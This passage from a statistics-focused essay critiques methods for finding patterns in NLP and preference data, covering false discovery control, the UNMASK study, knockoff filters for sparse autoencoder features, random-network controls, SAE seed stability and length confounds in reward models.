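| 9 | 0.570 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | no | no |

The fifth p-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the procedure reports five discoveries, compared with two under Bonferroni. The third p-value, 0.016, is above its threshold of 0.015 but still counts as a discovery because p-values further down the list meet theirs.

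The procedure controls the share of false discoveries by tying its threshold to the number of results it reports. With R results, the final threshold is αR/m. At most m features have no effect, and each falls below that threshold with probability αR/m, so we expect at most about αR false discoveries. Dividing by R gives a false share of at most about α. This is only a sketch, since R itself depends on the data. The real rate is usually lower. According to *Multiple testing* (2026), it is at most α times the share of features that have no effect, provided the p-values of those features are independent.

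In UNMASK, the largest p-value to pass was 0.00399, so at least 42 of the 516 tests passed. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0001.

The guarantee covers the whole list, so a developer who reads only part of it can see a much higher share of false discoveries. For example, if five of 100 discoveries are false and ten of the 100 concern refusals, all five false ones could be among those ten.

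### What it assumes about dependence

Mined features are rarely independent. Statisticians have also proved that the procedure works under a kind of positive dependence in which, roughly, a small p-value for a feature with no effect never makes small p-values for other features less likely. This condition is hard to establish for tests that look for effects in either direction.

For twenty years, most statisticians believed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided tests on normally distributed estimates, however the estimates were correlated. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025) cited several simulation studies in support. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved the conjecture with a counterexample and proof that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90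 minutes. In the counterexample, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% when the target is 1%.

The example uses one random factor that affects every estimate. When the factor takes certain values, the real effects look stronger, so more of them pass and the threshold becomes more lenient. At those same values, features with no effect also produce more extreme estimates, and some of them pass too.

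An excess of 0.04 percentage points hardly matters in practice, but Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found worse cases. With a target of 5%, the actual false discovery rate can reach at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. These examples are deliberately extreme, and an increase from 5% to 6.3% would matter little to a developer. But these rates are averages. In Lei's construction, the proportion of discoveries that are false stays near the target most of the time and occasionally approaches 100%. If features are strongly correlated, false discoveries can occur together, and a developer with one dataset gets a single outcome rather than the average.

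A stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg works under any dependence between the tests. It divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. For 516 tests that sum is about 6.8, so the target falls from 5% to 0.73%. That is a large reduction to guard against a false discovery rate one to three percentage points above target, and ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg seems good enough for choosing which patterns to investigate.

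### Passing twice, and what it costs

UNMASK puts 70% of the examples in a discovery set and 30% in a confirmation set. A rule must be significant and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both sets.

Ravuru and Srivastava say they adjusted their confirmation p-values with Benjamini-Hochberg, but the published values appear to be unadjusted. For the rule about "always" and "never", they report 0.018, the same as the unadjusted figure calculated above. Two other published values also match their unadjusted figures. An adjustment would have raised every p-value except possibly the largest.

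The missing correction only slightly weakens the claim that the patterns exist. If 5% of the 42 discoveries were false, about two rules would be false, and each would have a 2.5% chance of passing again in the same direction. The expected number of false rules left is therefore about 0.05.

The sizes of the effects are much less certain. One rule, which is true of six examples, has an odds ratio of 10 with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 86. It still came first in the final ranking, because UNMASK ranks rules by an average of their odds ratio (on a log scale), precision and coverage, all measured in the confirmation half. Precision is the share of examples with the pattern that have the label, and coverage is the share of examples with the label that have the pattern. UNMASK also uses the confirmation half to group similar rules and keep the best of each group.

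The confirmation half therefore helps determine which patterns rank highest, and the published odds ratios come from the same examples. These odds ratios need to be corrected for selection, with the kind of method that Neufeld and colleagues review, or re-estimated on a third set of examples not used in the ranking.

Splitting the data also makes real patterns easier to miss. Suppose a pattern's true effect is three standard errors when measured on all the data. With a p-value threshold of 0.004, a single test on all the data would find it 55% of the time. Under UNMASK's split, it would pass the discovery test 36% of the time and a confirmation test at 0.05 38% of the time. It would therefore pass both 13% of the time. An effect of five standard errors would be found 98% of the time without the split and 71% with it.

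GPT-4o never saw the labels, so UNMASK could validly have tested all 172 rules on all 5,000 examples without splitting them. A split can still give a cleaner estimate of each effect, but UNMASK loses much of that benefit by ranking the rules on the confirmation half. The rules are code, so running them on more data takes almost no compute, and MNLI contains several hundred thousand other labelled examples. Confirming the ten final rules on a fresh sample would have solved most of these problems.

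### Editing the pattern out

Ravuru and Srivastava then test whether trained models rely on the ten patterns. They use BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they trained to classify the MNLI pairs.

UNMASK first looks at examples where the rule is true but its usual label is wrong. A model that relies on the pattern should predict the usual label too often on these examples. All ten rules passed this screening on both models. But the excess could come from something else the examples share, so GPT-4o rewrites examples to make the rule false without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the rule is now false, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the answer. UNMASK counts a model as using a pattern if removing the pattern lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with p < 0.01.

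BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same in all three training runs. The largest drop, 15 points, came from a rule that checks whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words, which is associated with the label "implies". The three patterns that only BERT used all concern contradictions.

The positive results are fairly convincing, but the edits often remove several patterns at once. In one example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" in the hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown" and deleted "all" from the premise, which removed four of the ten patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured drop is an upper bound on what each pattern contributes.

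Some edits also change the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 50 of the MNLI edits and found that five had changed the meaning, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". Most of these errors moved the correct answer towards "neither", so even a model that read the text perfectly would lower its probability for the original label. If a tenth of the edits lowered that probability by 50 points in this way, the average would fall by five points. That couldn't explain a drop of 15 points, but it could explain most of the smallest drops that counted, which were just under seven. A useful control would be to make edits of similar size that leave the pattern in place, and subtract their effect.

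The negative results are weaker. Neither model appeared to use the rule about "always" and "never", despite its odds ratio of 10. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, close to the 7.9 points for negation in the hypothesis, which did count as used. The results differed because the negation test had 421 edited examples and this one had 27. According to the paper, a test that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one seen on BERT, assuming a significance threshold of 0.05. At the 0.01 threshold the paper used, the chance is only about 13%, so BERT may well have used the pattern.

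RoBERTa's three extra negatives vary in the same way. For one, removing the pattern had almost no effect in 78 examples (p = 0.91). The other two had p-values of 0.10 (75 examples) and 0.17 (47 examples).

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where it found words like "terrible" and "superb". It could test whether BERT used five of the patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and every result was negative, with average changes of 0.26 and 0.67 points. It is reassuring that the test can return a negative result, but this doesn't show that BERT ignores the word "terrible". The edited review had to remain negative, so other words still expressed the same opinion, and BERT could evidently classify the review from those.

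Better evidence that the MNLI patterns matter comes from HANS, a test set that other researchers built to catch models relying on shared words. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on the patterns, its accuracy on HANS rose from 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 65%.

All of these edits test a classifier, not the people who labelled the data.

### Preferences, or how the benchmark was built?

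Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages of UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They didn't test any model there, so the results describe only the data. In most of the benchmark, each prompt has one preferred response and three rejected ones. The number of significant patterns varies widely across the benchmark's six parts.

| Part | Prompts | What makes a response the preferred one | Significant patterns |
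| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct short answers | 195 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the original prompt, not an altered version | 163 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines, while the other three comply | 61 |
| Maths | 183 | Its answer matches a majority vote, checked by hand | 4 |
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges agree that it is accurate | 3 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program finds that it meets a stated constraint | 0 |

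Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) say they chose accuracy tests for *RewardBench 2* partly to avoid the subjectivity of human preferences, although UNMASK's paper calls it a human preference benchmark. Nobody voted on the responses, so the patterns can't show what voters like.

The most striking result is a rule in Safety with an odds ratio of 161. The paper's main text attributes this figure to apologetic refusals, but its full results attribute it to a narrower rule that requires both a prompt about personal information and a refusal phrase in the response. Apologetic language alone has an odds ratio of 25.5.

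Even 161 is less exact than it looks. The published figures fit a confirmation half in which the rule was true of 22 of the 135 preferred responses and none of the 405 rejected ones. The odds ratio would then be infinite, so the usual fix is to add half a response to each count:

(22.5 × 405.5) / (0.5 × 113.5) ≈ 161

The 95% interval runs from about 10 to 2,700. The association certainly exists, but it is expected, because Malik and colleagues built each Safety item from one response that declines and three that comply. UNMASK has recovered how the items were built. On LMArena, where people did vote, refusing lowered the win rate by 31 points, so a developer who read the Safety result as a general human preference would get the direction wrong.

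Focus is harder to interpret. Responses of more than 300 words are rejected 82% of the time, which is not far above the 75% rate for all responses. The shorter responses are more informative. They make up about a sixth of the total, and nearly 60% of them are preferred, compared with 25% by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava connect this to known format biases in reward models. A simpler explanation is that the altered prompts produced longer answers.

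These patterns are still useful for checking whether the benchmark is easy to game. A reward model that always gave refusals the highest score would do very well on Safety without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

In the precise instruction following part, none of the 95 candidates was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava say that the data either contain no surface pattern or contain one that their rules can't express. The sample may also have been too small. With 160 prompts, a rule true of half the responses would need an odds ratio of roughly 2.6 to have an 80% chance of passing even the discovery test, and a rule true of a tenth of them would need nearly 5.

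The way the data was built also makes it likely that a search will find no patterns. Constraints differ from prompt to prompt, so a rule that identifies good answers to one will rarely work for another. Malik and colleagues also took all four responses to each prompt from the same model, which removes differences in style between models. In Maths, by contrast, the opening "let me help you solve this step by step" has an odds ratio of 22.7, but this phrase may just be a habit of one model that is good at maths.

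### Why a pattern can replicate and still mislead

The Safety pattern would replicate across any split of RewardBench 2, because both halves come from the same process. The same applies to preference data in which every annotator followed the same instructions or every response came from the same few models. A developer needs other datasets to learn whether a pattern holds more widely.

Partial conjunction testing can formally check whether a pattern replicates in at least a given number of datasets. *Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging* (Dey, Vesely and Dickhaus, 2026) uses it to test whether a brain region is active in at least a given number of people, and it could be applied to preference datasets in the same way. Suppose five datasets give p-values of 0.0001, 0.002, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.4 for a preference for lists. To test whether the preference exists in at least three, we drop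 the two smallest p-values and combine the other three, because if at most two datasets had the effect, the remaining three should look like chance. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.006, so the claim holds for at least three datasets. For at least four, the combined p-value is 0.065, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The tests should be one-sided, because otherwise a preference that reverses between datasets would count as a replication.

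A split can also fail when the two halves aren't independent. UNMASK assigns individual rows to the halves at random and balances only the labels. With four responses to a prompt, there is about a 75% chance that some land in each half. This probably explains an odd discovery in the Ties data, where responses containing the names of Harry Potter houses are more likely to be preferred. One prompt probably asks for the name of a house and has correct answers in both halves, though Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the pattern to annotation noise. If they had kept each prompt's responses together, that prompt alone could not have made the rule replicate.

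Annotators cause the same problem. Suppose 500 annotators each judge 50 pairs. People on average have no preference about some feature, but individuals do, and their tastes account for 5% of the variation in votes on it. By chance, these 500 people will lean slightly one way. If each person's votes are spread over both halves, both halves will show the same lean.

The calculation below gives the chance that this nonexistent general preference appears significant at 0.05 in both halves and in the same direction. "Clustered" standard errors account for the similarity between votes from the same person.

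| Split by | Standard errors | Chance of a false replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | Ordinary | 6.7% |
| Annotator | Ordinary | 4.2% |
| Vote | Clustered | 1.1% |
| Annotator | Clustered | 0.1% |

If the votes were independent, the answer would be 0.1%. Splitting by annotator helps little by itself because ordinary standard errors are too small in each half, so an analyst also needs to correct the standard errors. If many annotators also judge the same prompts, the confirmation half should ideally contain only new annotators and new prompts, which means discarding votes by new annotators on old prompts and by old annotators on new prompts.

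### When the confirmation half wears out

A developer who dislikes the first results may change the prompt, rerun the search and check the confirmation half again. After enough rounds, the confirmation half no longer provides an independent test, even if the developer never searches it directly.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 confirmation examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the confirmation set was over 63%, though its true accuracy was 50%.

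As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, which puts a program between the analyst and the confirmation data. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as the strength of a pattern. If the discovery and confirmation values are close, the program returns only the discovery value. If they differ by more than a randomized threshold, it returns the confirmation value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering. The analyst learns very little about the confirmation data from each answer, so fitting later choices to chance patterns in that data is difficult. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

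The mathematical guarantee is impractical for preference data. The theorem's constants require about 55 million confirmation examples to answer 100 questions to within five percentage points, with a budget of ten failures and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say these settings aren't meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiment. The theorem also assumes independent examples, so with preference data each annotator would have to count as one example.

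The same paper also has a more practical result. If everything an analyst has learned from the confirmation half fits into k bits, the chance that the next test gives a false positive rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. A pass-or-fail answer is one bit, so a developer who has seen only five such answers can still validly test a new pattern they suggested by dividing the threshold by 32, from 0.05 to about 0.0016. After ten answers the divisor is 1,024. The rule also works for dependent votes if the test accounts for the dependence, but it requires the developer to count the answers and never look at the estimates.

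## Comparing findings with fakes: knockoffs, shuffled labels and random networks

A developer who has reused the confirmation half of the data too often to trust it can still check what a tool reports when there is nothing to find. The developer replaces the features, the labels or the network that represents the text with a fake that can't contain the pattern, then runs the same analysis again. If the fake produces findings just as strong, the original findings are poor evidence. Each of the three replacements exposes a different kind of error.

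### A synthetic twin for every feature

The knockoff filter gives each feature a synthetic twin. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that works for any relationship between features and label. Swapping any set of features with their twins must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, so the twins have the same correlations as the originals. The twins must also contain no information about the label beyond what the originals contain, which is guaranteed if the program builds them without using the labels.

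The analyst fits one model to originals and twins together and gives each feature a score:

W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its twin|

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to score below its twin as above it, so its W is equally likely to be negative or positive. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of these null scores behave like independent coin flips. We can therefore use the negative scores to estimate how many positive scores are due to luck. If three twins outscore their originals by at least t, then probably about three useless features outscore their twins by at least t.

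The *knockoff+* rule turns this into a threshold. For a target false discovery rate q, it takes the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports every feature scoring t or more. For example, suppose q is 0.2 and twelve features score 14, 13, 11, 10, 9, −8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and −2.

| t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Ratio |
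| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |

The smallest t that meets the target is 3, so the filter reports ten features.

Unlike the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, knockoffs need no p-values, and the guarantee holds however the features depend on one another. They also test a more useful hypothesis than separate regressions do, because a feature counts as null if it adds nothing once all the other features are known. For LMArena's three overlapping features about refusals and noncommittal answers, a knockoff analysis would test whether each adds anything to the other two.

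Because of the extra 1 in the numerator, a filter with a target of 10% reports at least ten features or none, which is a drawback for short lists. Only seven of LMArena's 22 named features passed the Bonferroni threshold, so the filter might well return nothing, even if all seven are real. Candès and colleagues also describe a conditional randomisation test, which would suit such a list better. It redraws one feature many times from its distribution given the other features and recomputes that feature's importance each time. The p-value is (1 + the number of redraws with importance at least as high as the real feature's) / (1 + the number of redraws). With 22 features, 439 redraws of each are enough to reach the Bonferroni threshold.

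### Are 129 sentiment features real?

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the filter to SAE features using 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. The data included no comparisons between responses, so the experiment tests the method but provides no evidence about preferences. Enkhbayar ran the sentences through Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and kept the 512 SAE features with the highest average activation out of 32,768. With a target of 10%, the filter selected 129 of the 512, at a threshold of 0.158.

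The threshold formula requires (1 + N)/129 to be at most 0.1, where N is the number of features that scored −0.158 or lower, so N is at most 11. Coin flips would almost never produce a split as uneven as 129 to 11. If the twins were valid, many of the selected features carry information about sentiment.

The paper's other evidence is weaker. It reports a large gap in scores between selected and rejected features (a Cohen's d of 1.79, meaning the averages are 1.79 standard deviations apart), but the features were selected by those scores, so a gap is inevitable. Selecting the top 129 of 512 random draws from a normal distribution would give an even larger Cohen's d of about 2.7.

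Enkhbayar also reports an accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the same sentences that trained the classifier. The paper describes this classifier in one passage as using only the selected features, and in another as using all 512 features and their twins. The difference matters because a classifier with more columns can fit random labels better. An ordinary linear classifier fitted to 4,096 coin-flip labels would get about 57% of them right with 129 columns, or somewhat more if the columns had been selected using the same labels, and about 72% with 1,024 columns. The penalty in Enkhbayar's regression would lower both figures. Accuracy on unseen sentences would have shown how much of the 77.4% came from overfitting.

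A more basic problem is that the twins may not be valid. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution with roughly the same averages and correlations as the real features. But SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest score is active in only 5% of the sentences, while its twin is almost never zero. The two columns are easy to tell apart, which breaks the swapping condition. If a regression fits chance patterns more easily with a sparse column than with a smooth one, useless features will beat their twins more than half the time, and the negative scores will understate the number of false discoveries.

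It is unclear how much this matters. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the errors in modelling each feature given the others. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) likewise says that valid twins require a very good approximation of the features' distribution. However, in a simulation in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019), normally distributed twins kept false discoveries under control even though nearly every value was −2, 0 or 2. Those values were symmetric around zero, unlike SAE activations. Enkhbayar could check this directly by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from 50 chosen features, and counting how many of the other 462 the filter selects.

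The twins are random too, and all the results come from one model, one layer and one random seed. Repeating the analysis with new twins would show which of the 129 features depend on the particular twins drawn. Even with valid twins, the guarantee limits only the average share of false findings over many such analyses, so Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report "at most 10%" of these 129 as false is too strong.

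The least justified conclusion is that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations. Under the filter's definition, a feature that closely tracks sentiment counts as null if other features already supply the same information. The method can also easily miss real features. Enkhbayar uses the same covariance gap between every feature and its twin, and Candès and colleagues warn that this gap tends to be tiny when there are many features. Each twin is then nearly a copy of its original, so a regression can't distinguish the two.

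Judging by the scores, more than 129 features probably matter. Of the 512, 332 scored above zero, so at most 180 were negative. Null features are equally likely to score above or below zero, so at most about 180 of the positive scores should come from nulls. That leaves at least 150 features with some signal, or about 30%. It's also a mistake to call the features with strongly negative scores "misleading", as Enkhbayar does, because some null features should lose to their twins by chance.

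### The dead salmon and the random network

Other fakes replace the whole system being studied. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for testing thousands of places.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the same demonstration with a BERT network whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. The experiment feeds it 300 film reviews, averages the activations for each review, and tests the main directions of variation in every layer for a correlation with sentiment. Many of the correlations are significant at the 0.05 level. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests, and says these weak correlations would probably not remain significant with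 one.

A correction would not remove the other result, which is that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations) predicts the sentiment of unseen reviews better than chance. A random network still turns each word into a fixed set of numbers, so the average for a review depends on which words it contains, and the probe can learn to detect the word "awful". The activations do contain information about sentiment, but that information comes from the reviews.

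*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four kinds of failure, and each has a counterpart in preference mining.

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, the seed or a missing correction.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. On HH-RLHF, 32 features captured only 30% of the reward model's gain over guessing.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If "refuses harmful requests" and "gives short, vague answers" describe nearly the same pairs, the votes can't show which one is right.
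- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** An analyst measures that a feature predicts votes, then reports that voters value it.

The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of these, because better error bars do nothing to fix it.

Its proposed test is to run the method on the real network and on B randomised versions of it, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

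This is valid for any B, but p can never be below 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are just enough for a threshold of 0.05.

When the test used 1,000 reviews and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. Beating chance by a wide margin was therefore not evidence that training had produced the result. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. For the locations of places, the word embeddings of another model, Pythia-160M, explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Adding random layers on top of them lowered this to about 38%, and only the trained model's later layers clearly did better than the random ones.

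These results show that guessing is the wrong baseline for a claim about what a network has learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made that advantage significant.

Researchers who mine preference data usually make claims about voters instead. If a random network can also predict that voters reject refusals, the pattern is still real, but the embedding model wasn't needed to find it, and the pattern may be tied to particular words such as "sorry".

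Feature names are more vulnerable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and had another model explain the features. In many settings the explanations scored about as well as those for trained models, although the features mostly responded to just one or a few tokens (words or parts of words). Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every token fresh noise each time it appeared. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, held parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

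A readable name that passes a fidelity test doesn't show that an SAE has found anything special. Movva and colleagues compared SAE features with raw embedding dimensions, which nobody trained to be readable, and the raw dimensions still produced about two-thirds as many passing names.

### Controls for preference data

Four controls carry these ideas over to preference mining.

| Control | What changes | What it detects |
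| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels | A coin flip decides every vote | Findings created by the search, by selection or by a leak of the labels |
| Random embeddings | Noise or random word vectors replace the embeddings | Names that pass without meaning, and patterns that need no trained embedding |
| Word-count baseline | A simple model of word frequencies replaces the tool | Patterns that amount to particular words |
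| Planted patterns | A known rule decides some votes | Real patterns that the tool misses |

After shuffling the labels, the analyst has to rerun every step that used them, including the steps that chose which results to show. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain why with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a convincing result when the claim is true divided by the chance when it is false. Suppose a tool returns a convincing pattern for 90% of real preferences. If it also does so for 45% of shuffled datasets, a convincing pattern only doubles the odds that the preference is real. If it does so for 5%, the odds rise 18-fold. More fluent or detailed output doesn't change the ratio unless it also makes true and false patterns easier to tell apart.

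With Movva and colleagues' method, only the regressions need rerunning on the shuffled labels, because the SAE never uses the votes. With Inverse Constitutional AI, the language model must propose new principles from the shuffled labels. This would take little computation for the two LMArena users with 9 and 12 labels. Running the method on 99 shuffled versions of a user's labels would show how often it matches them as well as it matches the real ones, even if the user has no preferences.

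Flipping votes one by one also destroys the consistency of each annotator, which makes chance patterns look rarer than they are. A better shuffle flips one coin per annotator and reverses either all of that person's votes or none. It preserves the strength of individual tastes while removing any average direction. (It assumes that, without a general preference, opposite tastes would be equally common.)

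Shuffling can't reveal confounds, since it removes the preference for the confound along with everything else. If the analyst can measure the confound, as with length, they can instead fit a model that predicts votes from length alone and draw artificial votes from it. If a tool reports a preference for lists in these data, it is detecting length.

Random embeddings can be made in two ways. One is to give every response fresh noise, which removes all meaning, so any feature name that passes the quality check is a false pass. The other is to give every word a fixed random vector and average the vectors in each response, which preserves information about vocabulary, much as the random BERT did. A word-count model tests more directly how much vocabulary alone can predict. If its AUC on LMArena votes were close to the SAE features' 0.700, the SAE would only be adding a readable summary of information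 already in the word frequencies. This matters for relabelling because a rule based on apologetic words would miss a refusal phrased politely in other terms.

### Measuring what a tool misses

The controls so far test for false findings. To measure how often a tool misses real patterns, an analyst needs data with a known pattern. An early example is the set of synthetic preferences that Findeis and colleagues built for Inverse Constitutional AI. But a rule like preferring cats to dogs, which decides the votes in 30 pairs, is about as easy to find as a planted pattern can be.

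For a more realistic test, the analyst could take real responses and choose a property that a program can detect, such as mentioning a price. The analyst would reassign the votes on pairs where only one response has the property, so that this response wins somewhat more often than the other. Repeating this with rarer properties and weaker preferences shows how rare the property or how weak the preference can be before the tool fails to detect it.

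Sample size limits how small a planted effect a tool can detect. If 1% of 25,000 pairs differ on a property, the standard error of the win-rate change is about 6 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 32 features, the planted effect must be about 25 points to have an 80% chance of passing the significance test. If a tool misses a 40-point effect, it probably never proposed the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues show that the proposal step can fail badly. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, ranging from common to very rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. These SAEs had as many features as the artificial data, so the percentages don't carry over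 to an SAE with 32 features. Such an SAE would probably still favor common features, because training rewards any SAE for reducing the total error.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimate what a search has missed without planting anything. They collected 317 million human judgments of creative and professional work, from short stories to patents, and ran four discovery tools on them in repeated rounds. The estimate borrows from ecology, where researchers judge the size of an animal population by how often they catch the same animals again. If most proposals in the latest round are repeats, little is probably left to find. In simplified form:

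value still missing ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ) + an allowance for rare, valuable criteria

G is the improvement in prediction from the last round, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If 20 of 200 proposals were new and the round improved accuracy by 0.9 points, about 0.1 points of improvement remain, plus the allowance.

Tools that share a blind spot will keep repeating the same findings, so the search will look complete even though it has missed something. Inverse Constitutional AI never proposed that LMArena voters prefer unsafe responses, and more rounds of the same search might not have changed that. Using four different tools reduces this risk, and planting known patterns in the data can test for it directly.

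Spangher and colleagues also check the model that scores each text by planting questions with known answers, such as how many question marks a sentence contains. They rescore any batch in which the model gets these wrong. This catches careless scoring, though a model can count question marks correctly and still misjudge politeness.

Some preferences may be impossible to put into words. Spangher and colleagues estimate that, even allowing for undiscovered criteria, only 61–85% of the predictable preference in fields such as creative writing and peer review can be described in words. Planted rules always have a description, so a tool could find all of them and still miss preferences that have none.

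### Would another seed find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights, so the same data can yield different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the others. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30%.

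Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A feature that is easy to interpret may therefore not appear in another run.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more stability in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the SAE's reconstruction or the language model's predictions.

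But together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activations in every run, so they weren't random. Each SAE divided that region differently. Something similar could happen with preferences. One run might separate "refuses" from "is brief", while another finds "refuses briefly" and "is brief but helpful". The two lists could predict votes equally well and still lead a developer to relabel different pairs. A feature's failure to reappear is therefore good evidence that its exact boundaries are arbitrary, but only weak evidence that voters don't care about what it measures.

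Both studies used far larger SAEs than Movva and colleagues' 32-feature ones. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs overlap more, so the short lists are probably more stable than these percentages suggest. Movva and colleagues did check a second seed, but they compared descriptions, which can match even when the features behave differently. A more direct check would run SAEs from, say, 20 seeds on the same pairs and correlate the feature values. For each reported feature, the analyst could then give the share of runs with a close match and the range of its win-rate changes.

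Gerasimov and colleagues also build new SAEs from the features that recur most often across seeds. After a little more training, these reconstruct the data almost as well as ordinary SAEs. A developer who wants a dependable list of common preferences could use the same method, but it would work poorly for finding rare problems because most of the features it discards are rare.

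## Length, refusals and sustainability: true correlations that mislead

A pattern can pass every test described so far, recur under every random seed and in every new sample, and still mislead a developer about why people voted as they did. Length is the best-known example.

### What researchers know about length

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) says that researchers have found reward models favouring longer responses, whatever their quality, since the first language models were trained with RLHF. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues traced this to the training data, where longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones, so a reward model can learn to use length as a stand-in for quality.

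Length still biases reward models, but not always towards longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths questions, where a writer can pad an answer without making it wrong. An older model rewarded the padding, while some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and penalised it. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward, but both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Length is partly a sign of quality, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs.

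### When adjusting for length changes the answer

Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response with a list and one without. The list response is longer in 800 pairs and shorter in 200. Voters pick the longer response 70% of the time and don't care about lists. The list response then wins 560 of the 800 pairs and 60 of the 200, or 62% overall. The second row of the table shows the result if voters mildly dislike lists, which lowers the list response's win rate by five percentage points in both groups.

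| Voters' view of lists | Wins when longer (800 pairs) | Wins when shorter (200 pairs) | Wins in all pairs | Average of the two groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent | 70% | 30% | 62% | 50% |
| Mild dislike | 65% | 25% | 57% | 45% |

Once we give the two groups equal weight, the preference for lists disappears in the first row and reverses in the second. More data would not have revealed the mistake, since a win rate of 57% over 100,000 pairs would be about 44 standard errors above 50%.

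Adjusting for a confound matters only if the confound influences the vote and also differs systematically between responses with and without the feature. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of short scenarios that called for a utilitarian judgement. Each extra token raised a scenario's odds of winning by 7–15%. But the two scenarios in a pair averaged 14.4 and 14.7 words, so adjusting for length changed the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points.

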